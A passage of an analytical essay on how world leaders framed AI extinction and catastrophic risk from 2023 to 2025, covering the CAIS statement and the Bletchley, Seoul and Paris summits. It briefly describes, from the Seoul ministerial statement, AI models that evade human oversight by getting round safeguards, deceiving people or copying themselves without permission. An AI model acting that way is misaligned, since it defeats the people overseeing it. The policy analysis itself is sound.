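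The working group kept to its instructions, and on 7 September the digital and technology ministers of the G7 (2023) endorsed an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI, based on the communiqué's priorities. By then the ministers had broadened their subject slightly to "advanced" AI systems.

### Downing Street, 24 May

Four days after Hiroshima, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed the technology's risks, "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". It was the first time Downing Street had acknowledged an "existential" risk from AI, although the white paper had already done so for the government as a whole.

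The sentence does not show what Sunak believed. Elsewhere in the account, his staff attributed opinions to him directly. He "made clear" that AI was "the defining technology of our time" and "set out" how regulation would have to keep pace. But the existential threats appear only as something he and the company heads "discussed", with no sign of who raised them. The account was also a joint statement, so its wording had to suit the company heads as well as Sunak. All three company heads signed a public warning about extinction six days later, and they may well have raised the subject, but Sunak could equally have asked about it.

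Comparing the white paper directly with the account of the meeting is risky, because the white paper is a long policy statement from a minister and the account is a page of news from the prime minister's office.

| | White paper, 29 March | Downing Street statement, 24 May |
|---|---|---|
| Place of existential risk | One example, in a box on risk assessment | One of three risks named in a short text |
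| Likelihood | "Low probability" | Not mentioned |
| Purpose of the Foundation Model Taskforce | To build British capability and secure the benefits | To improve public services and "advance approaches to AI safety" |

The Foundation Model Taskforce was a new government team with an initial £100 million, named after the large models that underlie systems such as ChatGPT. Its change of purpose was the most practical of the three differences because it gave people and money to safety work. In eight weeks the government had made existential risk much more prominent, but it had not changed its plans for regulation. Sunak's staff described the approach as "agile" and referred readers to the white paper for details.

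### One sentence, 350 names

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence warning: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

*A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), in the New York Times, reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk from AI. They included Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and two Turing Award winners, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists professors from Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics and nuclear technology. The only former head of state it names is Kersti Kaljulaid, president of Estonia until 2021.

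Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the statement, as IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) pointed out. No leader from Meta signed. The tech writer Jürgen Geuter doubted that the company heads who did sign were serious. If they were, he wrote in a post quoted by Curzon in *Digital Leaders Urge Action Against “Risk of Extinction From AI”*, "they wouldn't keep building these systems".

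Geuter's objection has some force against Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, whose companies kept training larger models, but much less against Hinton, who had given up his job, or the academics, who had no models to sell. A company head might also believe that the technology is dangerous and that a rival would build it anyway, though that belief is convenient for anyone who wants to keep building it.

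The statement was much easier for a politician to use than the pause letter had been. The statement's signatories did not say whether extinction would come through misuse or loss of control, how likely it was, or when it might happen. They asked for no moratorium, regulator or treaty. In Robert Entman's terms, they supplied a problem and a judgement about its importance, but left out the cause and the remedy. Endorsing the letter would have required a prime minister to explain why the laboratories were still training models, while endorsing the statement required no change to the policies they had already planned.

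In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, gave some of the detail that the statement left out. He wanted international cooperation on the scale of the effort to prevent nuclear war, and he compared the moment to the years before the atomic bomb. He also listed malicious use, misinformation and "disempowerment" as immediate risks that deserved attention. Leaders who took up the statement generally quoted its sentence without his explanation.

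Sunak responded within days, saying that people would be concerned by reports of existential risk and that he wanted to reassure them that the government was looking at them carefully. In June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. Biden met AI experts and academics in San Francisco on 20 June to get a view from outside the companies, according to a CNN report reproduced by The American Presidency Project. He said he wanted to hear "directly from the experts", and spoke of "risks" and "promise". In July seven US companies agreed with his administration on voluntary rules for safety, security and trust.

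### From San Francisco to Strasbourg

On 13 September, von der Leyen read out the full sentence in her yearly State of the Union address to the European Parliament. She said AI would improve health care and productivity, but "we also should not underestimate the very real threats". She then introduced the sentence as a recent warning from "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" (European Commission, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, 2023).

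Von der Leyen, the head of the EU's executive, quoted the statement in a major speech fifteen weeks after a campaigning organisation published it. The center had collected the signatures before publishing, which made the statement front-page news. Some of the signatories also had access to leaders. Altman and Amodei had met Biden on 4 May and Sunak on 24 May, and Altman was due to meet von der Leyen in the week the statement appeared, according to Curzon. There is no evidence that he suggested the quotation to her, and she could have seen it in newspapers across Europe.

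Von der Leyen did not name the center. She attributed the warning to hundreds of experts, which gave it more authority than a small Californian non-profit could have. She did not mention that other experts disagreed. She added her own claims that AI was "moving faster than even its developers anticipated" and that there was a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it.

She proposed a global framework with three "pillars", which were guardrails, governance and guiding innovation.

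To provide guardrails, von der Leyen asked the Parliament and member states to adopt the AI Act quickly. The Commission had proposed this law in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release, and designed it mainly to regulate how AI is used, with the strictest duties for uses such as hiring or policing. Negotiators were adding rules for general-purpose models, so the law could eventually cover some of the systems that worried the signatories. But von der Leyen called it a "pro-innovation" law and did not explain how it would reduce the risk of extinction.

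She wanted AI governance to include an equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. Scientists, technology companies and independent experts would take part in the new panel, which would study "the risks and its benefits for humanity". The Italian news agency ANSA (2023) opened its report with this proposal. This part of the passage best matched the warning, because researchers disagreed about whether AI could cause extinction, and an assessment of the evidence would help a government decide how much to do. But the IPCC had decades of temperature records to assess, whereas the feared AI systems did not exist yet and the companies held most of the relevant data.

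Under the heading of guiding innovation, von der Leyen announced that AI start-ups could train their models on Europe's public supercomputers. Start-ups using borrowed computing time were unlikely to build the sort of machine Hinton feared, but the announcement was still an odd one to make a minute or two after a warning of extinction. It makes more sense as a response to worries about Europe's competitiveness. Earlier in the speech, she had called for Europe to keep its "edge" in critical technologies and asked for money for AI and microchips. She had also mentioned AI among the challenges facing workers. The speech thus combined the competition and present-harms frames with a quotation about the end of humanity, and most of its concrete proposals related to the first two.

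In a post titled *La Presidente von der Leyen e il "rischio di estinzione da IA"*, a contributor to the Nexa Center's Italian mailing list called the passage a textbook case of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the officials who are supposed to regulate it. Some evidence supports this. Von der Leyen repeated a warning that the heads of three leading companies had signed, offered companies seats on the panel and praised voluntary commitments. But she also pressed for a binding law that would apply to those same companies, which a captured regulator would be more likely to delay. Her repetition of the warning shows that its signatories influenced what she talked about, but establishing capture would require evidence that they also influenced the rules.

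### Asserting, reporting and avoiding

A leader can assert that AI might destroy humanity, report that experts think so, or not mention the possibility. Summaries can easily blur these differences, which affect how much the leader has committed to.

| Leader | Date | Wording | Treatment of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 4 April | AI "could be" dangerous | Avoided |
| Joe Biden | 4 May | "enormous danger" | Avoided |
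| G7 leaders | 20 May | "opportunities and challenges" | Avoided |
| Rishi Sunak's office | 24 May | "existential threats" | Reported as a topic of discussion |
| Ursula von der Leyen | 13 September | "risk of extinction" | Reported, with partial endorsement |

Of these leaders, only Kaljulaid asserted the extinction risk on her own authority, by signing the statement. She had already left office, so her signature did not commit a government. Biden's two entries are the least certain, because "enormous danger" could include extinction. "Avoided" describes his words and does not necessarily mean that he chose not to mention extinction.

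Von der Leyen came closest to asserting the risk herself. She called the threats "very real" in her own words and then immediately quoted the extinction warning, so a listener could reasonably conclude that she meant extinction. But "threats" is plural, and she never said how seriously she took this particular one. Because she had only quoted the warning, she could distance herself from it if it later looked foolish.

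Citing experts protects a politician, but von der Leyen and Sunak also had a respectable reason to do it. She had trained as a doctor and he had worked in finance, and neither could judge from their own knowledge whether a future model would escape control. Citing people who had spent their careers on the subject was more honest than claiming to be certain themselves, though it would have been more honest still to mention that LeCun disagreed.

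When Sunak quoted the same sentence on 26 October, LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority alongside pandemics* (2023) presented the warning as his own.

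## What did leaders say and sign at Bletchley and Seoul?

Six days before the Bletchley summit opened, Sunak gave a long speech at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. Only one sentence was about extinction, though the start of LBC's report could make it seem like the subject of the speech. He also talked about an eye hospital, benefit fraud, nuclear fusion and his reluctance to write new laws.

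### Sunak at the Royal Society

Sunak (2023) began *Prime Minister's speech on AI* by calling himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology. He had spent the morning at Moorfields Eye Hospital, where staff were building a model to predict a stroke or Parkinson's disease from a picture of someone's eyes. He ranked AI with the industrial revolution, electricity and the internet. He said that a speech about such opportunities would have been "the easy speech", and that the responsible one was about the dangers.

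Sunak's government had just published its own analysis of those dangers, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies, and he cited four from it. He said AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, terrorists could use it to spread destruction on a greater scale, and criminals could exploit it for cyberattacks, disinformation, fraud or child sexual abuse. He also said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases", people could lose control of AI completely, through superintelligence.

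The first three dangers are all forms of misuse, which Sunak listed roughly from the worst to the most familiar. The fourth is the most extreme and has no human culprit, and it is the only one he called unlikely.

Straight after his remark on superintelligence, Sunak quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction, introducing it with the word "Indeed". The signatories had not specified how AI might cause extinction, but listeners would have understood from the context that they feared machines beyond human control. Some did, but others were more worried about engineered diseases.

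Sunak immediately reassured his audience that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now" and said some experts thought "it will never happen at all". Von der Leyen had left out the disagreement among experts when she quoted the same sentence in September. Sunak argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be "incredibly serious", even if they were unlikely, and because many of the biggest developers were themselves issuing the warning.

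He then announced that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He called this a point of principle, because Britain believed in innovation, and he also doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for a technology they did not "yet fully understand". The government would instead test AI models itself, through a new AI Safety Institute, so that companies competing to build the best models quickest would no longer be "marking their own homework".

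One speech could contain all five elements because testing makes sense under almost any view of the danger. Government scientists may notice signs that a future model could escape control, and if that fear is groundless, they will still have learned something about fraud and bias, at little loss to the country. Barack Obama's advisers reasoned similarly in 2016, when they recommended research that would be worth doing whether or not superintelligence was coming. Sunak also argued that a reputation for safe AI would bring jobs and investment to Britain, so he could present the same policy as a response to the risk of extinction and as a reason to build a supercomputer costing almost a billion pounds.

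Sunak's argument is weakest on regulation. He cited ignorance about AI both as a reason to take an unlikely danger seriously and as a reason not to legislate against it. Someone equally unsure of what the models could do might conclude that companies should have to prove them safe before selling them. His alternative to legislation also depended on the companies' goodwill. They had "trusted the UK with privileged access to their models", and without a law they could withdraw that access.

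### The closing speech

Sunak spoke again on 2 November, at the end of the summit. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023), he said the summit's achievements would "tip the balance in favour of humanity". He listed a similar range of harms in one sentence, including bias, misinformation, misuse by "bad actors" and losing control of AI completely. He did not mention extinction or weapons. He also did not repeat that loss of control was unlikely or that experts disagreed about it.

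The greater change was in his confidence. In October he had said that even the developers "don't always fully understand what their models could become capable of". A week later he said the summit had shown "both the political will and the capability to control this technology". His evidence was four agreements:

- a joint declaration on the risks
- a scientific report, with Yoshua Bengio in charge
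- government testing of new models before release
- further summits in South Korea and France.

These were real achievements for two days' work, and they are good evidence of political will. But none of them was a method for controlling a powerful AI system, so they are weak evidence that it can be done.

Sunak told reporters that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary, but that for now it was better to move quickly without laws, according to LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023).

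### Who came

Few heads of government travelled to Bletchley. The leaders' photograph published with The Jordan Times' *Political and tech leaders tackle AI safety at inaugural summit* (2023) shows eight people. Only Sunak and Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, led a national government. The others were von der Leyen of the European Commission, António Guterres of the UN, US Vice President Kamala Harris, Australia's deputy prime minister, and economy ministers from France and Germany.

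Fumio Kishida of Japan attended online (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *AI Safety Summit*, 2023), and Lee Hsien Loong of Singapore planned to do the same (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong's Participation in the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The Japan Times (2023) also lists Canada's Justin Trudeau as attending, but he is not in the photograph, so he may have joined online too. Joe Biden did not attend, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) noted.

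The countries agreed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, when ministers and officials were meeting, a day before the leaders' session. The Declaration is therefore better evidence of what governments were willing to endorse than of what presidents and prime ministers thought.

### The Bletchley Declaration

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Declaration. Sunak said that every nation represented at the summit had signed, but this may not be quite right. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo's Participation* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists New Zealand among the governments present, and New Zealand did not join the Declaration until October 2024. The list also omits Chile, which did sign, so the mistake may be in the list.

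*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), as published by the UK government, opens with the "enormous global opportunities" of AI. It then lists fairness, privacy, bias and deceptive content among the issues it calls "critically important". It turns to frontier AI only in the fourth paragraph, where it says, in its best-known sentence, that there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", from the most significant capabilities of these models.

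"Deliberate or unintentional" covers both misuse and loss of control. A few lines earlier, the signatories had said the risks might come from "intentional misuse" or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems making disinformation worse. Further on they raised the digital divide and the needs of developing countries, so the text contains four of the six frames that leaders have used for AI risk. It omits science fiction and competition between states. Competition would have been hard to mention in a text that both the United States and China had to accept.

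The passage on AI that G7 leaders agreed in May 2023 did not mention catastrophe. Less than six months later, all seven of their governments agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to the potential for catastrophic harm. So did Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and other countries that had played no part in the G7 text.

The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration could agree partly because they left so much open. They did not say how much harm would be catastrophic, how likely it was or when it might come. Catastrophic harm could mean a pandemic that kills millions or a week without electricity. "Issues of control" could mean a chatbot that ignores an instruction or a superintelligence that nobody can switch off. The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear. The signatories did define frontier AI, as highly capable general-purpose models that match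 or exceed "today's most advanced models", along with some narrower systems that could cause harm. But that standard rises as models improve, and a model at the frontier in November 2023 would look weak three years later.

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reported that participants found misuse, "loss of control" and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing". "Loss of control" is much plainer than the Bletchley Declaration's "unintended issues of control", and Britain did not need 27 other countries to approve it.

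The promises in the Declaration are modest, and none of them was to stop, slow down or license AI development. The signatories agreed to study the risks together and develop "respective risk-based policies", which might differ from country to country. They encouraged companies to be open about their plans to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. They also asked one another to consider the importance of a "pro-innovation" approach, a phrase that Sunak's government had used in the title of its white paper.

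Some participants suggested stronger measures, according to the Chair's Summary. One suggestion was that governments might in certain circumstances presume a model dangerous until its makers had proved it safe. Others were that governments test models during training, give companies' voluntary promises legal force, and require an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure such as a power grid. The participants agreed to return to these ideas at the next summits.

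### What China's signature meant

China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology. He said Beijing was ready to do more to help build an international "governance framework", according to the South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023). In the same newspaper, Sim reported that analysts hoped China and the United States could cooperate on regulating AI while competing over other technology.

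By signing the Bletchley Declaration, the Chinese government accepted in writing that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm, including by accident, and that countries should cooperate on the problem. This was valuable because critics of Western limits on AI often argue that China would ignore the danger and race ahead, which is harder to argue about a government that has formally acknowledged the danger.

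A Chinese vice-minister signed the Bletchley Declaration, which imposed no obligations, but China did not take part in the summit's most practical agreement. On the second day, ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed government testing of new models. China is not among the countries listed in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Sunak described the participants as "like-minded". Reuters (2023) reported that China said it had attended a ministerial meeting that day, although Britain had not included it in the like-minded group. When a journalist asked why China had been left out, Sunak did not answer directly and said he had achieved the outcome he wanted.

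The state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times, in *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance*, complained of a "hypocritical approach" to China that would "only hobble global cooperation in AI". Britain's position was still defensible, because testing an unreleased model can reveal how to misuse it, and few governments would share that information with a rival. That reluctance also shows how narrow the agreement with China was, since the two sides could describe a common danger more easily than investigate it together.

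### Were present harms neglected?

Harris made the best-known criticism of the Bletchley summit's priorities in a speech at the US embassy in London on the summit's first day. She was speaking for Biden, who had signed an executive order on AI that week, as well as for herself. Theresa May, who had talked about biased algorithms at Davos in 2018, was in the audience.

Harris (2023), in *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, warned of cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and biological weapons that could endanger millions, and said these threats were "without question" profound. But she said other threats were already causing harm and "to many people, also feel existential". She imagined an elderly man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner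 threatens her with fake explicit photographs, and about the family of a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She wanted "AI safety" to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

The new definition was deliberate. A White House official told reporters that "Defining AI Safety" was one of the speech's three main aims, according to a note kept by The American Presidency Project.

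Harris was right that the harms she listed were already happening. People had gone to prison after false matches by facial recognition, while superintelligence was still hypothetical. She was less persuasive in calling such harms "existential". Losing health insurance can ruin a life, but the end of humanity is a far larger harm and would leave nobody to put things right. A law against biased algorithms also would not stop an engineered disease. Her other examples of existential threats were attacks that people might carry out with AI, and she did not mention the risk of losing control of it.

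Although she stressed present harms and Sunak warned of extinction, she went further than he did on regulation. She called the companies' voluntary promises only "an initial step" and said that without strong government oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing.

Two days earlier, more than 100 civil society organisations had made a related complaint in an open letter to Sunak, coordinated by the Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and the data campaign group Connected by Data. The signatories called the summit "a missed opportunity", according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023). They thought the agenda was too concerned with "remote" existential risks. They also objected to the guest list, saying that the companies that built the frontier systems were helping to shape the rules while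 the workers and communities most affected were on the margins. UNI Global Union, an international trade union federation that joined the letter, quoted its description of the summit as "a closed-door event".

The organisers replied in the Chair's Summary, which said participants had noted that work on frontier risks was "not mutually exclusive" with work on existing harms, and that current harms deserved "the same energy". The hosts also said their Safety Institute would examine bias and misinformation as well as loss of control.

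The reply was partly fair about the agenda. A government can regulate hiring software and test frontier models in the same year, and the signatories had put a paragraph on everyday harms before the one on catastrophe. But a two-day summit has limited time, and its main products, the scientific report and the testing agreement, were both about frontier AI. The reply was weaker on the guest list. The hosts mentioned about 150 participants, some from civil society, and earlier discussions with the Royal Society, the industry group techUK, the British Academy and the Alan Turing Institute, but no trade union was among those four.

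### Seoul: safety, innovation and inclusivity

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, co-hosted the next summit with Sunak in May 2024. The leaders met online on 21 May, and Kishida sent a video message. In his opening remarks, Yoon proposed safety, innovation and inclusiveness as values for AI, according to MLex's *AI Seoul Summit participants adopt Seoul Declaration, pledge commitment to responsible AI* (2024).

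In the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), published by the UK government, the leaders call safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". *Global leaders adopt Seoul Declaration at AI Seoul Summit*, from South Korea's Maeil Business Newspaper, presented the inclusion of all three as the summit's biggest achievement, because the focus at Bletchley had been "squarely on AI safety".

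The Bletchley signatories had already written about a "pro-innovation" approach and inclusive AI, but at Seoul the leaders made innovation and inclusivity goals equal to safety. They wanted rules that would foster "safe, innovative and inclusive AI ecosystems", and in an annexed statement on safety science they affirmed that safety was "a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation". They thus described safety as a means to innovation. Six months earlier Sunak had also linked the two, but he had presented safety first as a duty and second as good for business.

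The leaders used "inclusivity" in two senses. They promised to bridge digital divides "between and within countries", which concerns who benefits from AI, and to bring a wide range of people into discussions about governing it. They made a poor start on the second promise, because only ten countries and the EU, all of them rich, joined the leaders' text. The same group had backed the testing agreement at Bletchley.

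At Seoul, the leaders referred to a "broad range of risks" but did not name any catastrophe or mention weapons, misuse or loss of control. The statement their ministers issued the next day does mention these three. The two documents are easy to confuse because they came from the same summit and Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published them on a single page, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

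| | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Declaration | Seoul Ministerial Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1 November 2023 | 21 May 2024 | 22 May 2024 |
| Agreed by | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU | Ministers of 27 countries and an EU representative |
| China | Included | Not included | Not included |
| Description of the harm | "serious, even catastrophic" | "broad range of risks" | "severe risks" |
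| Weapons | Concern about biotechnology | Not mentioned | Chemical and biological weapons |
| Loss of control | "unintended issues of control" | Not mentioned | Models that "evade human oversight" |

The ministers' language was more precise than anything agreed at Bletchley. They wrote that a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons, or if it was able or inclined to escape oversight by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. Unlike "issues of control", these are behaviours a laboratory can test for. The ministers planned to work with companies on thresholds, the points at which a model would be too dangerous without further safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France. This continued part of the Bletchley discussion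 about when a model needs to pass a test, though the ministers set no threshold themselves.

China, Brazil and Ireland had all joined the Bletchley Declaration but were missing from the ministers' statement, while Mexico and New Zealand were new.

The leaders at Seoul endorsed the safety institutes and noted new safety commitments by frontier AI companies. Governments also often leave technical detail to ministers, so the lack of detail in the leaders' declaration does not mean they had stopped believing in severe risks in the six months since Bletchley. But most people hear about a summit through the leaders' declaration, and the governments had kept the frightening details for a document that fewer people would read.

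### Biden's last two warnings

Sunak left office in early July 2024, and Biden ended his re-election campaign later that month. On 24 September Biden gave his last address to the UN General Assembly as president. According to the American Presidency Project transcript, he said AI brought "profound risks, from deepfakes to disinformation to novel pathogens to bioweapons". This was much more specific than the "enormous danger" he had mentioned to company heads in May 2023. Like Harris, he listed present harms alongside catastrophic misuse and did not mention machines escaping control.

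He put two questions to the other leaders, "with humility". He asked how they should govern AI together when countries and companies were racing "to uncertain frontiers", and whether AI would serve human dignity or give dictators "more powerful shackles" on the human spirit. He said that what governments had done so far was "just the tip of the iceberg" and that there might be "no greater test of our leadership" than AI. A year earlier, Sunak had called AI "one of the greatest tests of leadership we face".

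Just Security, a US law and policy site, discussed Biden's speech under the heading of existential threats, alongside Guterres, who had used that phrase about AI the same day. Biden had not used the phrase or said how bad an engineered disease could get, though one might conceivably threaten human survival.

In his farewell address from the Oval Office on 15 January 2025, Biden called AI "the most consequential technology of our time, perhaps of all time", and said nothing offered "more profound possibilities and risks", ABC 17 News reported. He also warned of a "tech industrial complex", adapting Dwight Eisenhower's 1961 warning about the power of the arms industry, according to CBS News. In 2023 he had asked the heads of tech companies to "educate us" about the dangers of AI.

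He also said that America, "not China", must lead in AI. At the UN, he had asked how the international community could govern the technology together. The audiences explain part of the difference, since a president addressing Americans has more reason to mention a rival than one asking other governments for help. But five days before Donald Trump returned to office, a US president was again describing AI as a competition, a framing the Bletchley signatories had kept out of their text.

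## What became of catastrophic risk at the Paris and New Delhi summits?

Two days before Biden's farewell address, Keir Starmer, Sunak's successor as Britain's prime minister, set out his plans for AI in *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Starmer, 2025). He began with the story of Deb Kelly, a prison officer who had collapsed with a stroke two years earlier. Doctors used AI to locate the blood clot, and the whole procedure took less than three minutes. Starmer called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and then discussed potholes, missed hospital appointments and lesson plans. Sunak had also begun his speech with a hospital, but he then discussed the dangers of AI.

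### Starmer and the "far bigger risk"

Starmer gave safety a few sentences. He acknowledged that such fast change could be worrying, "particularly when experts warn about safety risks", and said Sunak's government had been right to set up the AI Safety Institute, which he promised to build on. But he did not explain what the experts were warning about, so listeners could not tell whether he meant faulty diagnoses or engineered diseases.

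Starmer disagreed with Sunak about what else the state should do. "We shouldn't just focus on safety and leave the rest to the market," he said. This was a little unfair to Sunak, who had announced a supercomputer, but Starmer did want to go much further. He promised twenty times as much public computing power, and faster planning permission and grid connections for data centres. He asked whether Britain would be an "AI maker or AI taker" in what he called "the global race of our lives".

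Near the end, he said that fears of "a small risk" too often led people to miss a "massive opportunity", and that the "far bigger risk" was being left behind. He was talking about caution in public services, such as a hospital's reluctance to try new software, not about extinction. But falling behind was the only danger he discussed at any length, so the speech belongs in the competition frame.

Starmer hardly differed from Sunak on regulation, saying Britain would "test and understand AI before we regulate it". He also kept some of the same advisers. Matt Clifford, who wrote the plan Starmer was launching, had represented Sunak in the preparations for Bletchley. Demis Hassabis, who was "providing his expertise to the government", had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. These advisers knew the warnings well, so ignorance probably doesn't explain why Starmer said so little about them.

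### From safety to security

A month later, on 14 February, Starmer's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Its examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, to study criminal misuse of AI.

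When the institute lost the word "safety" from its name, it mainly gave up work on some present harms rather than on catastrophic risk. At Bletchley, the organisers had answered their critics by promising that the institute would examine bias and misinformation as well as loss of control. Now the government said that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", while weapons remained its top priority. Kyle insisted that its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start.

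It is less clear what happened to concerns about loss of control. Every example in the announcement involved a person using AI to do harm, and Kyle (2025) gave the same examples ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. The word "security" also suggests a human enemy, so it is an awkward label for the risk of a model copying itself without being told to.

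Yet ministers still raised the subject. In a written statement to Parliament on the day of Kyle's letter (Parallel Parliament, 2025), the government cited the first full *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio's team had published in January. The government said it had to consider that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that it could not ignore such risks. This was close to what Sunak had said in his speech at the Royal Society, but it now appeared in a ministerial statement that few voters would see.

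### Macron's two audiences

France and India chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Macron closed the first day with a speech addressed mostly to investors and company founders (Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*). He announced €109 billion of private investment, much of it for data centres, and said that, relative to France's size, this matched recent American announcements. He said, "We are back in the race now."

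Macron's best argument was that France has low-carbon electricity to spare for data centres, because it gets more than three quarters of its power from nuclear plants and exports the surplus. He said that "a good friend in the other part of the ocean", clearly Donald Trump, says "drill, baby, drill", whereas in France it was "plug, baby, plug". He also promised to simplify regulation and to approve data centres as quickly as France had rebuilt Notre-Dame cathedral.

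Macron mentioned few dangers. He said that France would go on protecting copyright and children, and that creativity would remain human. He was most concerned that Europe was "too slow". In 2018 he had told Wired that AI could jeopardise democracy, though even then he feared losing to the United States and China.

Macron spoke to investors mainly about competition and left "smart regulation" for the next day, when he would address heads of state and government, many of them from poorer countries. In that second speech he stressed unequal access to AI. "We do not want any subjugation," he said, and asked for "just and open access to these innovations for the entire planet", according to The Express Tribune's *France's Macron calls for equal access to AI for all nations* (2025). He also spoke of privacy, cyber threats and false information.

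### Modi's left-handed writer

Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, began his speech as co-chair with an example of bias in AI. He said an AI app can explain a medical report in simple language, but if asked to draw someone writing with their left hand, it will probably show them using their right, because the training data mostly shows right-handed people. The example made bias easy to understand without accusing anyone, and Modi used it to argue for better data and open-source systems.

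In the text published by India's Prime Minister's Office, Modi said that governance is "not just about managing risks and rivalries" but also about "ensuring access to all, especially in the Global South". The Global South, meaning the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, had the least computing power, talent, data and money. Modi called lost jobs "AI's most feared disruption" but said that technology had historically changed work rather than abolished it. He also wanted action on cybersecurity, disinformation and deepfakes. He used both the unequal-access and present-harms frames, with more emphasis on the first.

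In his closing remarks, he said that "some people worry about machines becoming superior in intelligence to humans". He answered that nobody "holds the key to our collective future and shared destiny other than us humans", and that this sense of responsibility must guide them.

Modi may have meant this as reassurance, or as a reminder to governments that the outcome depends on them. It fails as reassurance because people who fear superintelligence doubt that humans would still control their future. It is a reasonable reminder, but he did not say what governments should do. Still, he had raised the subject in front of the other leaders, which Macron had not done in his speech to investors, nor Starmer in his January speech.

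### Vance: opportunity, not safety

Trump, who had returned to office three weeks earlier, sent Vice President J. D. Vance to speak for the United States. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) said, "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety." He said safety had been "the title of the conference a couple of years ago" and that he had come to talk about opportunity.

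He made four points:

- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard".
- Excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off".
- AI must be free from ideological bias and must not become a tool of censorship.
- AI would make workers more productive and would "never replace human beings".

Vance framed AI as a competition between states. He told the summit, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." His frame was complete in Entman's terms. He defined the problem as the risk that the free world might miss a new industrial revolution or lose it to authoritarian governments. He blamed European rules on data and online content, as well as regimes that stole technology. He judged fear of the technology to be a failure of nerve, and his remedies were power stations, chip factories and lighter regulation.

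He said that the people demanding regulation most aggressively often already had an advantage in the market. When a "massive incumbent" asked for safety rules, he said, leaders should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. An Italian critic had made much the same accusation in 2023, when von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement that three leading company heads had signed.

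Leaders should ask Vance's question about any rule. Big companies can afford lawyers and testing teams, so an expensive requirement may hurt their smaller rivals more. But leaders can't tell from the answer whether the danger is real. A company can profit from a true warning, and many who signed the 2023 statement had no market position to protect.

Vance did not dismiss every catastrophic danger. He promised to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people", which comes close to the misuse frame, although his remedy was to keep AI away from enemies rather than make it safer. At the end he conceded that safety concerns still had a place, but said the priority now was opportunity.

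In *Emergency blog post*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage thought the main themes were roughly what people had expected from the new administration, but European leaders probably disliked hearing them in person. The Los Angeles Times article *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) reported "a widening three-way rift" over the future of AI.

### The Paris statement and two missing signatures

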